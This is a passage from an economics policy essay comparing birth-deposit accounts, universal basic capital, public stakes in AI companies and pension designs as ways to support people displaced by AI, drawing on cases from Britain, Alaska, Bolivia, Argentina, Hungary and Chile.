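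The table shows what $1,000 deposited at birth would be worth if nobody added to it or withdrew anything. Returns are after inflation, and the amounts are before tax. The last column shows the balance spread over 25 years of retirement at a 2 percent return.

| Yearly return | Value at 18 | Value at 65 | Monthly income from 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,700 | $6,800 | $29 |
| 5% | $2,400 | $23,800 | $102 |
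| 7% | $3,400 | $81,300 | $347 |

Even at 7 percent, the deposit would provide only a small part of retirement income. Most of its growth would also come late. At 5 percent, an owner who took the money out at 18 would have $2,400, while one who waited until 65 would have almost ten times as much.

A larger deposit could in principle fund a whole pension. To provide $2,000 a month, close to today's average Social Security retirement benefit, the government would have to deposit about $19,700 at birth if the account earned 5 percent a year, or $68,600 if it earned 3 percent. With 3.6 million births a year, that would cost $71 billion or $247 billion annually, compared with $1.7 trillion for Social Security. But the first pensions would not start until the 2090s, people already born would get nothing, and account holders would have to leave the money untouched for 65 years.

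A government can easily stop making deposits, as Britain's did. Britain opened accounts for children born from September 2002, usually with £250. After the financial crisis, a new government ended the program for children born from January 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them, though hundreds of thousands did not claim the money when they turned 18.

### Universal basic capital

Supporters of universal basic capital want everyone to own income-producing assets. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose wealth funds in which every citizen has an individual account. They note that the richest tenth of Americans owned 93 percent of shares in 2024. They argue that a basic income would leave that ownership unchanged, whereas universal basic capital would spread it before the assets produce returns.

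The difference from redistribution is smaller than Berggruen and Gardels suggest, because someone has to supply the assets. A government that taxes shareholders to buy shares for everyone else is still redistributing wealth. Several of the programs they admire, such as Australia's and Singapore's, take their money from wages, and Berggruen and Gardels acknowledge that large-scale displacement would call for a fund unrelated to jobs. One source they discuss is a 1 percent California tax on revenue that depends on users' data. At 2021 levels, it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian.

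American proposals for public stakes in AI companies differ greatly in size. Under a plan associated with President Trump and OpenAI, companies would donate shares voluntarily, and some industry sources expect stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposes putting half of the large companies into a sovereign wealth fund. In the earlier example, a 5 percent stake in AI companies worth $5 trillion paid each American about $30 a year, so a 50 percent stake would pay about $295.

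### Shares people can sell or claims they cannot

Dynan and colleagues describe two main ways to give individuals a stake. The government could give each person shares in an index fund at adulthood and let them sell at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling before old age. Or it could give each person claims on a public fund and convert them into a lifelong income at a set age. People could not sell these claims or borrow against them. A compromise would let people cash in claims early after certain life events.

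Claims that people cannot sell are much better suited to retirement. Nobody can spend them at 25, and the government can pool the risk of a long life. Suppose a 65-year-old has $100,000 earning 2 percent a year. If she wants it to last until 95, she can spend about $4,500 a year. A pool whose members live another 20 years on average can pay her roughly $6,100 a year for life.

People who aren't allowed to sell their shares can't use the money when they most need it. A displaced 45-year-old about to lose her home could not sell a claim worth $100,000. But shares that people can sell may soon end up with the rich again. When Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and company insiders acquired much of the stock.

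A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give three reasons why a government might provide capital instead. People might save too little, concentrated ownership could give the rich dangerous political power, and a large public fund could invest in private companies that small savers cannot buy into.

### Whether owners defend their income better than taxpayers

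The political case for ownership is that people fight harder for income from property they own than for a government transfer. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support people whose work it no longer needs. Democracy and the welfare state grew partly because industrial workers could strike, and displaced workers would lose that power. Shareholders could still vote on how companies are run and collect dividends even if a company moved abroad.

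Trammell and Ho also give the main reply, which is that rich countries already support many older and disabled people whose labor has little market value. Ownership would still depend on the legal system, because shareholders, like pensioners, need courts to enforce their claims.

Alaskans have defended the Permanent Fund much more successfully than their dividend. In 1999, 83 percent of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on state government, and the state has never spent the principal, which the constitution protects. Yet the governor halved the dividend in 2016, and the legislature has never restored the old formula. Older Alaskans still received their full Social Security benefits in 2016, which come mostly from a tax. In this case, benefits that people thought they had earned through work were safer than a dividend from a fund they thought of as theirs.

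Bolivians kept the pension even after they lost the shares. One government replaced the Bonosol with a much smaller payment, and the opponent who promised to restore it won the next election. Morales opposed the privatization that had created the Bonosol, but he raised the payment and extended it to more people. Voters seem to have cared far more about the money than about whether it came from dividends or a tax.

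Neither case tests universal basic capital directly, because Alaskans and Bolivians never held shares in their own names. But governments have taken over individual accounts as well. Argentina nationalized its private pension accounts in 2008, when they held roughly $30 billion. Two years later, Hungary threatened the future state pension rights of savers who did not return to the state system, and nearly all returned.

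In Chile, savers used their political power to get their pension savings early. During the pandemic, Congress let people withdraw 10 percent of their pension accounts three times, with minimum amounts that let people with small accounts take everything. The withdrawals helped many families through the crisis but left millions of people with empty accounts.
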